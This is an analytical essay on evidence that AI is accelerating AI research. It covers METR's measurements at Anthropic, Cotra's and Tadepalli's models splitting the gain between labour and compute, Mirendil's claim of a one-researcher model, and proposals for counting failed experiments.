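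METR found this puzzling, because in January Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported that a simple model improved the best known result on all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost. One possible reason is that people spent much more on searching for security flaws. Another is that AI companies keep their discoveries to themselves. The discoveries they announce can be modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up one important calculation by 23%, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by only 1%.

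Prime Intellect's agents also found only a 2% saving in the speedrun. Hundreds of people have already searched these contests, so they are poor places to look for undiscovered ideas. An agent might do better with questions that nobody has turned into a contest. Whether GPT-3 had a hidden ability in arithmetic was once such a question.

### Faster research at Anthropic

METR found stronger evidence inside Anthropic that AI speeds up research. It measured progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth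 in training compute didn't cause the change. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but the evidence for this is largely redacted.

METR also saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz. This is some evidence that ideas are not running out. But progress can speed up even if each discovery takes more work, as long as the total amount of work grows faster.

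Cotra estimates how much more labour Anthropic would have needed to cause the doubling through better methods alone. Because capabilities also depend on training compute, methods would have had to improve about two to three times as fast as before. Finding methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour would have had to grow four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold.

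Cotra estimates that ten times the labour produces two to three times the improvement in methods, so each unit of labour achieves about a quarter as much as before. But Cotra assumed that ideas get harder to find, so the estimate isn't evidence that they do. The staff reports are weak evidence because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. Kwa (2026) starts from a firmer number, the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Kwa calculates that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

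Karthik Tadepalli argues that AI deserves less of the credit. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but companies also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles what researchers can do and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. But researchers with twice as many experiments to run are more useful with twice the compute, so the company has a strong incentive to provide it. If it does, the rate of progress doubles, and on a logarithmic scale 55% of the gain comes from labour and 45% from compute. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI.

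The calculation depends on Anthropic's incentives. If chips were scarce, or the company needed them to serve customers, research compute may have grown more slowly than labour, and AI's share would be higher. The split also depends partly on how shared gains are credited, because the extra experiments would have been of little use without AI to write them, and AI would have achieved less without the chips to run them. If nostalgebraist is right that the cause was a late switch to large-scale reinforcement learning, both AI and the extra compute would have played a smaller role.

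The disagreement matters for the cost of discoveries. If AI labour produced most of Anthropic's acceleration, each discovery may now take less human time and perhaps less money. If the acceleration came from running many more experiments, each discovery may cost as much as before or more, and the company is paying for more of them.

### One researcher at Mirendil

Mirendil, a start-up that automates AI research, claims that agents have made such work cheap. In October 2026 the company announced that one researcher had trained Mirendil-Base, a coding model with between 100 and 500 billion parameters, in three and a half months for less than $10 million. According to 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), the sum covers the agents' tokens, data processing and all the research experiments. Agents wrote more than 99% of the code, while the researcher chose what to try and which results to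 trust.

Mirendil chose not to use an existing pretraining program, buy data or train on other models' outputs, although the agents could consult popular open-source projects. In the company's own tests, some of the model's scores came close to those of leading open models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4. Mirendil credits better model design, a better mix of data and faster low-level code.

This is a company's account of its own product, published three weeks before Mirendil announced a $1 billion funding round. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) notes that the founders had worked on similar problems at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, so the lone researcher had unusually experienced colleagues. 字母榜 doubts that the project has made it much easier for anyone else to train such a model.

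If the account is accurate, the need for a large team has fallen sharply since OpenAI named 284 contributors to GPT-4. But building a good model from mostly known methods is not the same as discovering a new method. Cheaper engineering helps discovery indirectly, because an outsider who sees that two methods would work well together, as with MuZero and SPR, may now be able to build both.

### Counting the failures

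A useful record would list each year's discoveries, what each one cost, and how large its gain was at the same few amounts of compute. It would also have to include failed experiments. Suppose researchers spend $1 million on 1,000 trials one year and make 10 useful discoveries, then spend $5 million on 5,000 trials the next year and make 20. The success rate has fallen from 1% to 0.4%, and the cost of each discovery has risen from $100,000 to $250,000, yet anyone counting only papers would conclude that cheap ideas were becoming more common.

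The record should separate large gains from small ones, since a field could keep producing 2% improvements long after its last fourfold one. It should also count the people and agents searching, because more searchers can hide a falling success rate. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish related figures, including how fast their methods improve, how they divide research spending among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

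Failed experiments are easier to count when agents run them, because a program can log every run. Prime Intellect's whole search for its 2% gain would cost $21,000 to $42,000 at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Muon's first record run cost $5 to $10 and produced a larger gain, but nobody has published how many failed optimizers came before it, so these figures aren't enough to tell whether improvements have become more expensive.
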